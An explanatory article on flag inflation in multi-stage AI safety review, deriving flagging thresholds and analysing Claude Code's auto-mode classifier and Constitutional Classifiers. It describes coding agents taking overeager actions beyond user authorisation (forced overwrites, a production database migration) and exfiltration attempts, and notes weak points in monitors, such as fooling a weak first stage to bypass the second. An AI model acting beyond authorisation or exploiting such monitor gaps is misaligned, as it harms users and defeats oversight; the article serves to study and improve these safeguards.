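# Inflation of first-stage flags in multi-stage AI safety review

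## What staged review is and what its rates count

Staged review is a way to check many items for harm when checking every one carefully would cost too much. In AI safety, the items may be questions people ask a chatbot, the chatbot's replies, or commands a coding agent is about to run. A cheap first stage, the screener, examines every item and flags those that look harmful. A slower, more expensive second stage, the reviewer, examines only the flagged items and decides which flags to keep. Either stage can be a small trained classifier, a prompted language model, or a person.

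Computer scientists call a chain of classifiers built this way a cascade. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitoring Google's language models, traces the idea to Paul Viola and Michael Jones's 2001 work on object detection, in which a layer that needed little computation rejected the great majority of negative examples and heavier computation was used only on the doubtful ones. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study that used language models to sort 69,290 research papers by topic, ran its detailed prompt only on the 8,374 papers that a first prompt had kept, which cost about 81% less than running it on all of them.

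In many safety systems, the reviewer can cancel or soften a flag but can't act on items the screener let through. A false alarm therefore matters fairly little, since the reviewer will probably correct it, while a miss is permanent. So the people who tune the screener have a reason to make it flag more than they would if its flags were final. This extra flagging, called flag inflation, makes a first-stage flag rate unreliable on its own as an estimate of how much harm there is.

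### One item's path through two stages

Suppose someone asks a chatbot which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. The screener estimates the probability that the message is harmful and flags the message if that probability is above a threshold. If the message isn't flagged, the chatbot answers and no later stage examines the exchange. A flagged message goes to the reviewer, which may read the rest of the conversation or reason at length before deciding. If the reviewer upholds the flag, the chatbot refuses. Otherwise the reviewer releases the message and the chatbot answers, and the user may never know the message was flagged.

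Softening-only review can clear or downgrade a flag but cannot raise its severity or add items. A downgrade might turn an account ban into a warning. Similarly, in many countries, when only the defendant appeals in a criminal case, the higher court may cut the sentence but not lengthen it.

The reviewer can uphold only items that the screener flagged. It can remove false alarms, and it can also release harmful items by mistake, but it cannot recover a harmful item that the screener passed. The pipeline therefore never catches a larger share of the harm than the screener does, however good the reviewer is. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues built two-stage detectors for prompts about biological weapons and treated any prompt that did not reach the second stage as harmless. They noted that an attacker who can get the weak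 first-stage model to classify a prompt as safe with high confidence never has to get past the strong second-stage model.

Medicine has good measurements of the effect because doctors have long retested positive results with a better test. *A Cost-Effective Two-Step Approach for Multi-Cancer Early Detection in High-Risk Populations* reports a case–control study in which only people who were positive on a first cancer test took a second. Adding the second test raised the share of cancer-free people correctly cleared from 91.0% to 99.3%, but lowered the share of cancers detected from 49.9% to 39.9%.

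Pokharel, White and colleagues (2022), in *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, simulated COVID-19 testing on 100,000 people, 20,000 of them infected. A rapid antigen test alone found 14,000 of the infections and gave 2,400 false positives. Retesting its positives with a laboratory PCR test left 12,600 true positives and 48 false positives. Retesting its negatives instead raised the number of infections found to 19,400, but also raised the number of false positives to 3,952. Softening-only review corresponds to retesting the positives, so it produces very few false alarms but cannot find cases that the first stage missed, such as the 6,000 infections missed by the antigen test.

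Some designers deal with this at the screener. The first-stage prompt in *Whose Safety?* instructs the model to keep a paper in the ethics or safety class when it is unsure, because the second stage can remove a wrongly kept paper but cannot recover a wrongly dropped one. Others restrict the reviewer. In the security-auditing pipeline of *Beyond Code Reasoning* (2026), the reviewer may dispute a finding on only three mechanical grounds: nothing outside the tests calls the code, the data comes from a trusted source, or the target is out of scope. A prototype had two more grounds, which the designers dropped because they removed some true but minor findings for almost no gain in precision.

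The reviewer's records also leave out the cases the screener missed, so finding them takes a separate search. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents, used one language-model pass to extract episodes in which the agent went against the developer, and a second to discard records that the evidence did not support. The second pass could not find episodes the first had missed, so two annotators checked 30 sessions by hand and rated the completeness of the extraction at an average of 1.77 on a scale from 0 to 2.

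### The rates and their denominators

Most misreadings of these systems come from dividing by the wrong total. The table sets out the rates; "benign" means not harmful.

| Rate | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | harmful items | all items |
| Flag rate | items the screener flags | all items |
| Sensitivity of a stage | harmful items the stage flags or upholds | harmful items that reach the stage |
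| False positive rate of a stage | benign items the stage flags or upholds | benign items that reach the stage |
| Flag precision | harmful items among the flags | all flagged items |
| Release rate | flagged items the reviewer clears | all flagged items |
| Flag inflation | flag rate of the screener in the pipeline | flag rate of the same screener on the same items if its flag were final |

Machine-learning papers usually use "recall" for sensitivity. Medical papers use "positive predictive value" for precision and "specificity" for one minus the false positive rate. The "false negative rate" is one minus sensitivity.

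The false positive rate is the share of benign items that a screener flags, which is easy to confuse with the share of its flags that are false. A screener with a 6% false positive rate flags 6 of every 100 benign items, but nearly all of its flags can be false if benign items far outnumber harmful ones.

A rate is also ambiguous unless its stage is named. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a two-stage system for guarding Anthropic's Claude models, tested on a month of real traffic. Its reported "flag rate" of 0.05% is the share of queries that the whole system refuses. The first stage escalated about 5.5% of traffic, roughly a hundred times as much, and this is the flag rate as the table defines it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* avoids the ambiguity by giving both error rates separately for the first stage and the full pipeline.

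### A running example

Take 100,000 items, of which 200 are harmful, a base rate of 0.2%. The numbers are hypothetical, but the later sections use them throughout.

When the screener acts alone, its flag is final. At the threshold chosen for this use, it has 80% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate. It flags 160 of the 200 harmful items and 998 of the 99,800 benign ones, or 1,158 in total.

Suppose a reviewer now checks the same screener's flags, and a lower threshold raises the screener's sensitivity to 95% and its false positive rate to 6%. The screener flags 190 harmful items and 5,988 benign ones, 6,178 in all. The reviewer upholds 90% of the flagged harmful items and 5% of the flagged benign ones, about 470 in total, and releases the other 92.4% of flagged items.

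| | Screener alone | Screener in the pipeline | After review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful items caught, of 200 | 160 | 190 | 171 |
| Benign items caught, of 99,800 | 998 | 5,988 | about 299 |
| Total | 1,158 | 6,178 | about 470 |
| Share of all items | 1.16% | 6.18% | 0.47% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 95% | 85.5% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 6% | 0.3% |
| Precision | 13.8% | 3.1% | 36.4% |

Flag inflation is 6,178 divided by 1,158, or 5.3, but the pipeline makes fewer errors of both kinds than the screener alone. It misses 29 harmful items, 10 that never reached the reviewer and 19 that the reviewer released, where the screener alone missed 40. It wrongly stops about 299 benign items, where the screener alone stopped 998. An outsider who had only the first-stage counts would see five times as many flags as before, about 97% of them false, and might well conclude that the system had got much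 worse.

The improvement in sensitivity comes entirely from the extra flagging. If the operator had added the reviewer without changing the threshold, the reviewer would have upheld 90% of 160 harmful flags, or 144, and sensitivity would have dropped from 80% to 72%. Cunningham and colleagues noted that their two-stage bioweapons classifier system could also do worse than its first stage alone when the first-stage threshold was high. At lower thresholds, the system sometimes did slightly better than the strongest classifier on its own, which they attribute to the two models making different mistakes.

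The advantage over the lone screener also depends on the reviewer's accuracy. To keep at least 160 of the 190 harmful items, the reviewer has to uphold at least 84% of the flags on them. To keep false alarms below 998, it has to uphold fewer than one in six of the 5,988 flags on benign items. The assumed reviewer upholds 90% of harmful flags and 5% of benign ones, so it meets the first requirement by a fairly thin margin.

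The final rates are products of the stage rates. Sensitivity is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, and the false positive rate is 0.06 × 0.05 = 0.003. In *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, Gass (2020) gives the equivalent formulas for medical tests in series and cautions that they assume the two tests err independently. The assumption matters when someone measures the reviewer's rates on ordinary items and then multiplies them by the first-stage rates. In the running example, the 90% and 5% are shares of the items that reach the reviewer, so the multiplication is exact.

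In practice, the two stages' errors are often not independent. The benign items that the screener flags are the ones that look harmful, and they may look harmful to a similar reviewer too. *Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of language-model tools for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), works through a case with a 5% base rate. A screener with 90% sensitivity and a 30% false positive rate has a precision of 0.14, and adding a reviewer with 85% sensitivity and a 10% false positive rate raises that to 0.57. According to the survey, this gain disappears if both stages use the same model family with different prompts, since they tend to fail on the same inputs. In the running example, a reviewer that upheld 20% of the benign flags instead of 5% would leave about 1,198 false alarms, more than the screener produced when it ran without a reviewer.

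### Inflation and low precision are separate problems

Flag inflation is a change in how much a screener flags when the review arrangement changes, whereas flag precision is the share of flags that are correct. Low precision therefore doesn't show inflation, although people tend to reason that if nearly all of the flags are false, the screener must be over-flagging because someone else will check.

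Low precision can occur with no inflation whatever. The lone screener in the running example has final flags, so by definition its inflation is 1, and still 86% of its flags are false. Rare harm is enough to produce this, as the formula for precision makes plain:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

When the base rate is small, the benign term in the denominator far exceeds the harmful one unless the false positive rate is also small. Gass calculates that if 2% of a population has a disease and a very accurate single-stage test wrongly flags 2% of healthy people, nearly half of all positives are false.

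Inflation can also occur while precision stays high. A screener with a very high threshold, acting alone on the same 100,000 items, might flag 40 harmful items and 2 benign ones. When a reviewer is added to check its flags, the operator lowers the threshold, and the screener flags 160 harmful items and 20 benign ones. Flags have risen from 42 to 180, an inflation of 4.3, and 89% of them are still true. Most of the extra flags are harmful items that the screener used to let through.

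In the running example, staging accounts for only part of the low precision. Adding the reviewer raises the share of false flags from 86% to 97%, so most flags would be false even without the second stage.

Precision and inflation also require different evidence. An operator can estimate precision by sampling flags and establishing which flagged items are harmful. To measure inflation, the operator needs to know how often the same screener would flag the same items if its flags were final. An operator who has only run the screener inside the pipeline does not have that number.

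## Why the best flagging threshold falls when a later stage can release

Flag inflation can occur even when operators are careful and have good incentives. An operator who only wants to keep down the total harm from errors will lower the screener's threshold after adding a reviewer that can release flagged items, because false alarms then do less harm while misses do as much as before. How far to lower it depends on how harmful each kind of error is, how accurate the reviewer is and how many resources a review takes.

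### Deriving the threshold

Start with a screener acting alone. Let p be its estimate of the probability that an item is harmful, C_M the cost of a miss and C_F the cost of a false positive, and suppose correct decisions cost nothing. Passing the item has an expected cost of p × C_M. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_F. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false positive (C_M = 20, C_F = 1), the screener should flag anything with more than a 1 in 21 (4.8%) chance of being harmful. Cut-offs for medical screening tests follow the same logic. In a worked example from the US National Academies, catching a slow-growing cancer early gains 0.5 years of survival and a false positive loses 0.05 years, so the formula gives a threshold of about 9%.

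Now add a reviewer who upholds a share s2 of the flags on harmful items and a share f2 of the flags on benign ones, at a cost of r per review. Passing an item still costs p × C_M on average. Flagging it costs r every time. If the item is harmful, there is also a 1 − s2 chance that the reviewer releases it by mistake, at a cost of C_M. If it is benign, there is an f2 chance that the reviewer upholds the flag by mistake, at a cost of C_F. So flagging is cheaper when

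r + p × (1 − s2) × C_M + (1 − p) × f2 × C_F < p × C_M

and collecting the terms in p gives

p > (f2 × C_F + r) / (s2 × C_M + f2 × C_F)

The reviewer in the running example has an s2 of 0.9 and an f2 of 0.05. If r is 0.02, a fiftieth of the loss from a false positive, the threshold is 0.07 / 18.05, or 0.39%, about a twelfth of what it was. Nearly all of the drop comes from the smaller loss from flagging a benign item, which falls from 1 to 0.07 on average. Flagging a harmful item still prevents an average loss of about 18, down from 20.

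When review is free, the rule is simpler in terms of odds (the probability that an item is harmful divided by the probability that it isn't). A lone screener should flag an item when the odds exceed C_F / C_M, and a screener with a reviewer behind it should flag when they exceed C_F / C_M multiplied by f2 / s2. Even a poor reviewer therefore lowers the best threshold, as long as it upholds flags on harmful items more often than flags on benign ones. Review costs raise the best threshold, but with these numbers r would have to reach about 0.81, most of the cost of a false positive, before the threshold returned to 4.8%.

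Pauker and Kassirer worked out the medical equivalent in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). Their "testing threshold" is the probability of disease below which a doctor should neither test nor treat. If the test itself carries no risk, the formula in Medical Algorithms' *testing and test treatment thresholds* is the one above with r set to zero. The test replaces the reviewer, the risk of treatment replaces C_F, and the benefit of treatment replaces C_M.

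They also derived a higher threshold, above which the doctor should treat without testing. The equivalent here is the probability of harm above which the operator does better to block an item outright than to have it reviewed, about 32% with the example's costs. Above that level, even an item that the reviewer had released would still have roughly a 4.8% chance or more of being harmful, so the operator shouldn't act on the release. Another National Academies text explains that a test is useful only if its result can move the probability across the treatment threshold. In its example, a patient's probability of disease would be 0.98 after an abnormal exercise test and 0.76 after a normal one, a difference many physicians would think too small to justify the test. A pipeline that sends every flag to review has no such upper limit, so it releases some items it ought to block.

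### The running example in costs

We can use these costs to calculate the cost of each arrangement in the running example. The "higher threshold" has 80% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate, and the "lower threshold" has 95% sensitivity and a 6% false positive rate.

| | Misses, at 20 each | False positives, at 1 each | Reviews, at 0.02 each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screener alone, higher threshold | 800 | 998 | 0 | 1,798 |
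| Screener alone, lower threshold | 200 | 5,988 | 0 | 6,188 |
| Two stages, higher threshold | 1,120 | 50 | 23 | 1,193 |
| Two stages, lower threshold | 580 | 299 | 124 | 1,003 |

Adding the reviewer saves 605, and lowering the threshold saves another 190, so about a quarter of the total saving comes from the inflation. Without the reviewer, the same lower threshold would more than triple the cost.

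The lower threshold adds 5,020 flags, of which 30 (0.6%) are on harmful items. That rate is above the 0.39% at which flagging is worthwhile with a reviewer, but far below the 4.8% required without one. The threshold fell by a factor of 12, while flags rose by a factor of only 5.3. How much a given drop in the threshold inflates flags depends on how many items lie between the old and new thresholds, which varies between traffic streams.

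The saving of 190 is sensitive to r. Before review costs, the lower threshold saves 540 in misses and adds about 250 in false positives, a net gain of about 290. Divided among the 5,020 extra reviews, that is 0.058 per review. If r is higher than this, the operator should return to the higher threshold, though having a reviewer remains worthwhile until r reaches about 0.54.

A reviewer who releases harmful items also weakens the case for flagging, because flagging a harmful item does little good if the reviewer will probably release it. The extra false positives and reviews add about 350 in losses, and each extra harmful item that the reviewer upholds prevents 20. The reviewer must therefore uphold at least 58% of those 30 items for lowering the threshold to be worthwhile. In the formula, cutting s2 from 0.9 to 0.5 raises the threshold from 0.39% to 0.70%, above the 0.6% chance of harm among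 the extra flags.

### The same result in economics and signal detection

The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1985) reached a similar conclusion about organisations in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, a discussion paper that the *American Economic Review* published in revised form the next year. They modelled how fallible people choose which projects to accept. In their hierarchy, a lower bureau examines every project and forwards those it accepts to a higher bureau, which must also accept a project before it goes ahead. In their polyarchy, two firms judge projects independently, and a project that one firm rejects can still go to the other. Staged review is structured like the hierarchy, with harmful items corresponding to good projects and flags to acceptances.

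If each judge accepts 80% of good projects and 10% of bad ones, and the judges err independently, the hierarchy accepts 64% of the good projects and 1% of the bad. The polyarchy accepts 96% of the good and 19% of the bad. With fixed standards, the hierarchy is stricter and loses more good projects.

Sah and Stiglitz then let each organisation choose its standards. Each judge sees a project's value with some random error and accepts the project if the observed value is above a chosen level. Sah and Stiglitz prove that the best level is lower in a hierarchy than in a polyarchy. Part of their explanation, which also describes flag inflation, is that the lower bureau knows the higher one will recheck whatever it forwards.

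Their proof is limited here because it assumes that both bureaus use the same level and compares the hierarchy with a polyarchy rather than with a lone judge. But the comparison with a lone judge should give the same result. A lone judge sets the level where marginal projects just break even. If a second bureau then rejects a larger share of the bad marginal projects than of the good ones, those projects turn a profit on average, and the first judge should start forwarding them.

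In Sah and Stiglitz's model, the higher bureau also loosens its standard, since everything it receives has already passed one check. The threshold formula leaves this out because it treats the reviewer's error rates as fixed. In practice, the reviewer can adjust to the screener, and the screener can adjust in turn.

Engineers met this problem when they designed networks of radar and sonar sensors that each make a local decision. Tenney and Sandell (1981), in *Detection with Distributed Sensors*, extended classical detection theory to such networks. Viswanathan and Varshney (1997) explain in their review, *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors*, that the best threshold at one sensor depends on the decision rule at the other and vice versa, so a designer has to solve for both at once. According to *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems*, Tenney and Sandell did not consider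 how to design the rule that combines the sensors' decisions. In staged review, the arrangement of the stages sets that rule as an AND rule, under which an alarm stands only if both stages raise it. For two independent sensors, the AND rule gives the first one the same odds threshold as the one derived above for free review.

With these costs, the reviewer should uphold a flag when the odds of harm, given the flag and whatever else the reviewer has found, are better than 1 to 20. At the higher screener threshold, a typical flag starts at odds of 160 to 998, or about 1 to 6. At the lower one, it starts at 190 to 5,988, or about 1 to 32, so the reviewer needs evidence about five times as strong to uphold it.

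A reviewer who makes this adjustment will uphold fewer flags, both benign and harmful. The share of benign flags upheld will usually fall proportionally more than the share of harmful ones, which lowers the screener's best threshold further. The best amount of inflation when both stages adapt can therefore be greater than the formula gives for a fixed reviewer. Adjusting the stages in turn may not find the best pair of thresholds. Viswanathan and Varshney point out that the coupled equations can have several locally best solutions, and that the designer has to examine each of them.

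### Early image-detection cascades

The face detector in Viola and Jones's *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (2001) has a deliberately over-inclusive first stage. The detector examines windows of an image at every position and scale, and almost none of them contain a face. One test set had 507 faces in 75 million windows. The standard training method set each classifier's threshold for low overall error, and Viola and Jones lowered it to avoid missing faces. Their example of a good first stage used only two simple image features. At the lowered threshold, it caught every face in a validation set and sent 40% of the windows without a face to the next stage.

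Viola and Jones credit Rowley and colleagues with an earlier face detector that used a fast, less accurate neural network to pick out candidate regions for a slower, more accurate one.

In the companion paper *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*, Viola and Jones wrote that each stage should aim for an extremely high detection rate and a modest false positive rate, rather than low error. They also changed the training method to penalise missed faces more than false alarms throughout training, instead of moving the threshold afterwards. At a 91% detection rate, this halved the complete detector's false positives.

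That detector had 38 stages, found over 90% of faces, and had a false positive rate of one in a million. If all the stages had performed equally well on the windows that reached them, each would have needed to let through 99.7% of the faces but could also have let through about 70% of everything else. Longer chains can tolerate stages whose individual false positive rates look very bad.

Designers still rely on the same asymmetry. *HydroJEV* (Mu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a fast screen for alarms in simulated water networks. The screen can settle a case only as harmless, and only when a separate set of rules agrees. It sends all other cases to a language-model reviewer. In tests on the original network, the screen kept 35–38% of cases from the reviewer without loss of accuracy. The reviewer still saw nearly two-thirds of the cases, although only half were real attacks or faults.

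### Exaggerated severity grades

The reasoning behind a lower flagging threshold also applies when a screener grades how serious an item is. Suppose a moderator grades posts from 0 to 10, and a senior reviewer can lower a grade but not raise it. The moderator thinks a particular post is equally likely to be a 4 or an 8. If the grade were final, 6 would be a sensible compromise. When a careful reviewer follows, 8 is the better grade, because the reviewer can lower an 8 to a 4 if the post turns out to be mild but can't raise a 6 to an 8. Grading high in this way does no harm as long as the reviewer reads every post.

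However, the grades of such posts fall by two points on average, and a busy reviewer may start taking two points off every post. A moderator who expects a cut of d points and wants the final grade to be right will report a grade d points too high. The table follows four posts through one round of these adjustments, starting from a habitual cut of two points.

| | Post A | Post B | Post C | Post D |
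|---|---|---|---|---|
| True severity | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Moderator adds 2 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Final grade after a cut of 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Final grade if the reviewer now cuts 4 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Moderator adds 4 in response | 7 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Final grade after a cut of 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

Post D loses a point straight away, since the moderator can't report an 11. The reviewer rereads a sample of posts and notices that the reported grades run about two points too high. The reviewer forgets that the usual cut already corrects for this and doubles the cut. The moderator responds by adding four points instead of two, and posts C and D end up with the same grade, so the reviewer can no longer tell from the grades which is worse.

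Exaggeration doesn't have to escalate like this. If the reviewer subtracts exactly the measured excess, the exaggeration stays at about two points, and anyone who knows the offset can still interpret the grades, except near the top of the scale. It escalates when the reviewer misjudges the excess or wants milder outcomes than the moderator does, because each then keeps correcting for the other's last adjustment. Exaggerated grades reach the top of a short scale sooner. If the only grades are warning, suspension and ban, a moderator who exaggerates by one step reports every suspension case as a ban, and the reviewer can't tell suspension cases from ban cases without reading the posts.

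### When inflation is not optimal

The derivation supports treating a high first-stage flag rate as normal for a well-run pipeline only if both stages consider the same consequences, the operator knows the reviewer's error rates, and the reviewer has time for the extra flags. Each of these assumptions can easily fail.

Both bureaus in Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy work to increase the profit of the whole organisation, but the team that runs a screener may not pay for reviews. It will then treat r as zero and choose a threshold of 0.28% instead of 0.39%. If it also faces no penalty for false positives that survive review, its best threshold is zero, which means flagging everything. A screener whose penalties differ from the system's costs can therefore inflate its flags well beyond what is best for the system.

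The error rates s2 and f2 are hard to estimate for a lower threshold, because an operator normally measures them on the flags the screener already produces, and lowering the threshold changes which items the reviewer sees. Viola and Jones found that the image windows that passed their first stage were harder to classify than typical ones, so later classifiers had higher false positive rates at any given detection rate. In a safety pipeline, the harmful items that only a lower threshold catches are those to which the screener gave lower risk scores. A reviewer who upholds 90% of the obvious cases may well uphold fewer than 58% of these.

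Misjudging how often the reviewer upholds benign flags can increase the cost just as much. Suppose the operator lowers the threshold, believing that the reviewer upholds 5% of benign flags, when it actually upholds 20%. The pipeline's cost is then 1,901, compared with 1,798 for the screener alone. At the higher threshold, the cost with the same reviewer would have been 1,343. The best threshold for this reviewer is about 1.2%, three times the one the operator chose.

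A single threshold may also be the wrong kind of rule. The formula treats s2 and f2 as the same for every item, but a reviewer can be good at clearing some kinds of false alarm and bad at clearing others. Viswanathan and Varshney note that when the sensors' errors are not independent, the best rule for each sensor is generally not a simple threshold. Trapeznikov, Saligrama and Castañón (2012), in *Multi-Stage Classifier Design*, proved a more general rule for systems in which every stage can either decide or pass the item on. For each item, a stage should compare the chance of error from deciding now with the penalty for using the next stage plus the errors expected after that. In a simulated example where the two stages measured different things, passing on the items the first stage was least certain about did much worse than their method, because the second stage couldn't always resolve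 them.

*The robustness of optimal organizational architectures* argues that organisations that use hierarchies and polyarchies usually have a suboptimal structure. In Viswanathan and Varshney's review, the best series arrangement of two detectors lets the second raise an alarm when the first has not raised one, which softening-only review forbids. But their analysis doesn't include a cost for consulting the second detector. In the running example, reviewing the 93,822 items that the screener passes at the lower threshold would cost 1,876 and could save at most 200, so the restriction is sensible. It would be much less sensible if a miss were thousands of times as bad as a false positive, as it might be for help with a biological weapon.

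The assumption that the reviewer has enough capacity is probably the one that fails most visibly. Suppose the reviewer can handle 3,000 items, which is enough for all 1,158 flags at the higher threshold but less than half of the 6,178 at the lower one. If the reviewer takes flags at random and the operator releases the rest unread, the total cost is about 2,545. If the unread flags stand, it is about 3,670. Both totals are higher than the total with no reviewer, and more than twice the 1,193 that the pipeline would have cost if the operator had not lowered the threshold.

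The formula can account for a full queue if r includes the value of the review that each new flag displaces. This raises r, and therefore the threshold, until reviewers have time for all the flags. An operator who counts only the reviewer's wages will set r too low and flag too much.

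## Deployed classifiers whose first stage is set to over-flag

When the reviewer is a language model, capacity is less of a problem than with human reviewers, because the operator can buy more reviews whenever flags rise, and r is mostly the cost of computing. Anthropic and OpenAI both guard their products with pipelines of this kind. Anthropic says explicitly that its first stages can over-flag because a second stage follows, which is consistent with the threshold formula. Its figures show very large drops in flags between the stages, but most don't show how much of the drop comes from inflation and how much from the ordinary errors of a classifier that uses little compute.

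### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code is a coding agent that uses Anthropic's Claude model to edit files and run commands on a user's computer. It normally asks the user for permission before doing either. Auto mode, which Anthropic described in March 2026, has a classifier make most of these decisions, partly because users were accepting 93% of the requests.

Many actions never reach the classifier. Tools on a fixed list run without a check because they can't change anything, such as file searches. Claude can also edit files inside the project folder without a check, since the user can review those edits later. The classifier examines everything else, including shell commands and web requests. It is Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a long prompt that sets out what to block, which exceptions to allow and how to judge whether the user authorised an action.

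In stage one, the model answers yes or no in a single token, without reasoning first, and the last instruction in its prompt is to "err on the side of blocking". If it decides to block, stage two gives the same model the same prompt, except that the last instruction asks it to reason carefully before deciding. If it still decides to block, Claude receives the refusal with a reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. Stage two never examines an action that stage one allowed, so this is softening-only review.

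Anthropic tested the pipeline on three sets of actions:

- 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, used to measure false positives.
- 52 real "overeager" actions, in which Claude was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. They come from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards.
- 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data to outsiders (exfiltration).

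| | Real calls wrongly blocked | Overeager actions missed | Exfiltration attempts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage one | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |
| Share of stage-one flags that stage two released | 95% | 11% | 4% |

The last row is calculated from the other two. Stage one flagged about 850 of the 10,000 real calls and stage two upheld about 40, so stage two released 95% of the flagged calls. Among overeager actions, the share caught fell from 93.4% after stage one to 83% after stage two, so stage two released 11% of the true flags (10.4 of every 93.4). These rates are almost the same as those of the reviewer in the running example.

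The overeager actions are the most realistic test of what auto mode misses, but 52 cases are too few for a precise rate. The full pipeline missed nine, or 17%, with a 95% Wilson confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The stage-one miss rate of 6.6% doesn't match a whole number of cases, since three misses would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. It might be an average over several runs, though Anthropic doesn't explain it. With three or four misses, the interval would be roughly 2% to 18%. Stage two would then have released five or six of the 48 or 49 true flags, with an interval of about 5% to 24% for that release rate. Because stage two can only soften flags, it can't reduce misses, so only the size of the increase is uncertain.

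These miss rates may also be optimistic. Anthropic tuned stage one on the same 52 cases, so its miss rate on new cases is probably higher than 6.6%. All 52 are also actions that someone noticed, and overeager actions that go unnoticed by people may be harder for a classifier to catch too.

The false positive figures have two smaller problems. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone checked the 10,000 calls for harmful ones. A few harmful calls would barely change the 8.5% first-stage rate, but if 10 of the 40 final blocks were correct, the pipeline's false positive rate would be 0.3% instead of 0.4%. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the 10,000 include calls that the fixed list would have let through without the classifier. If they do, the classifier flags more than 8.5% of the benign calls it examines.

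In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger, such as a deletion or a forced overwrite of shared code, but had wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks Claude to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to a forced overwrite. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt to fix this but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. This kind of error may be a particular risk for a reviewer that reasons, since looking for reasons to clear a flag can produce bad ones as well as good ones.

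Suppose the overeager and real-call rates apply to the running example's 100,000 items, of which 200 are harmful. Stage one alone would miss about 13 harmful actions and block about 8,480 benign ones. With stage two, the pipeline would miss 34 and block about 400. The second stage is therefore worth having unless a miss does nearly 400 times as much damage as a false alarm.

That ratio is plausible for a coding agent. Anthropic's log of past incidents includes attempts to run a migration on a production database, whereas after a false alarm Claude usually needs only one retry. But false alarms add up over a long session. Auto mode stops and asks the user for help after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. If it blocked 8.5% of benign actions, a session would reach 20 blocks after about 235 checked actions on average, compared with about 5,000 at 0.4%. A user who had to step in every couple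 of hundred actions might well switch the checks off, which Claude Code allows.

### Why 8.5% does not measure inflation

Flag inflation is a comparison of a screener with itself, so dividing 8.5% by 0.4% doesn't show that stage one flags 21 times as much as it should. Unlike stage one, stage two has no instruction to err towards blocking and can reason before it answers. Only the instruction has to do with inflation, because a classifier that can't reason would make more false alarms than one that can, even if its flags were final.

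To separate the two effects, Anthropic would need to run the single-token classifier on the same 10,000 calls with the instruction it would use if there were no second stage. If that version flagged 4% of the calls, inflation would be about 2.1, and the lack of reasoning would explain most of the remaining gap. If it flagged 8%, inflation would be only 1.06, and the lack of reasoning would cause nearly all of the false alarms. Anthropic has not published this flag rate.

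Anthropic tuned stage one to catch more of the overeager cases than stage two, and describes the 8.5% as the tradeoff. Some inflation is therefore very likely, but its size is unknown.

The 0.4% isn't stage two's own false positive rate either, because stage two examined only the 850 or so calls that stage one flagged. If it had examined all 10,000, it would have wrongly blocked at least as many, and probably a few more. It might also catch some of the overeager actions that stage one missed, so its own miss rate could be below 17%.

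### Constitutional Classifiers

Constitutional Classifiers are models that Anthropic trains to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about which content to allow. The original 2025 system had no second stage. One classifier checked the user's prompts, another checked Claude's responses, and a flag from either was final. The system refused 0.38% of production traffic and added almost a quarter to computing costs.

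The 2026 successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, introduced a cascade in which the first stage escalates suspicious exchanges to a second classifier instead of refusing them. Cunningham and colleagues explain that this let them tolerate more false positives at the first stage. It also let them use a weaker model there that needs less compute. In a summary for general readers, Anthropic compares the escalation to passing a customer's request up to a manager.

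In Cunningham and colleagues' first version of the cascade, the screener was a language model about a third the size of the reviewer. They set its threshold to flag the vast majority of examples from their internal attack tests, and at that threshold it sent about 10% of traffic to the reviewer. If reviewing an exchange takes one unit of compute, screening one takes a third of a unit, and the average per exchange is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units. The screener accounts for 77% of that, which matches the share they report. Extra flags add fairly little compute at this level. Escalating 20% of traffic instead of 10% would raise the total by less than a quarter.

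Unlike auto mode, this screener allows a rough estimate of inflation. In a separate experiment, Cunningham and colleagues ran it alone, with its flags final, and set its threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. When its flags weren't final, the same model flagged about 10% of traffic, or about 100 times as much.

The ratio is approximate because the two rates come from different traffic. Anthropic's production traffic seems to contain less that looks harmful than WildChat does. Two other systems that refused 0.1% of WildChat refused only 0.038% and 0.073% of production traffic. If the screener's refusal rate fell by a similar proportion, inflation would be between about 140 and 260. However, the researchers chose 0.1% to compare several classifiers fairly. An operator relying on this model alone might accept more refusals to catch more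 harmful content, and a standalone rate of 0.5% of production traffic would lower inflation to 20. Even so, this is much stronger evidence of inflation than the figures for auto mode, because the extra flags here come from lowering the threshold on one model.

The final system replaces the screener with a linear probe, a very simple classifier that takes almost no extra compute because it reads the internal activations Claude already produces as it writes. Over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the system refused 0.05%, so the second stage released about 99% of what the probe flagged.

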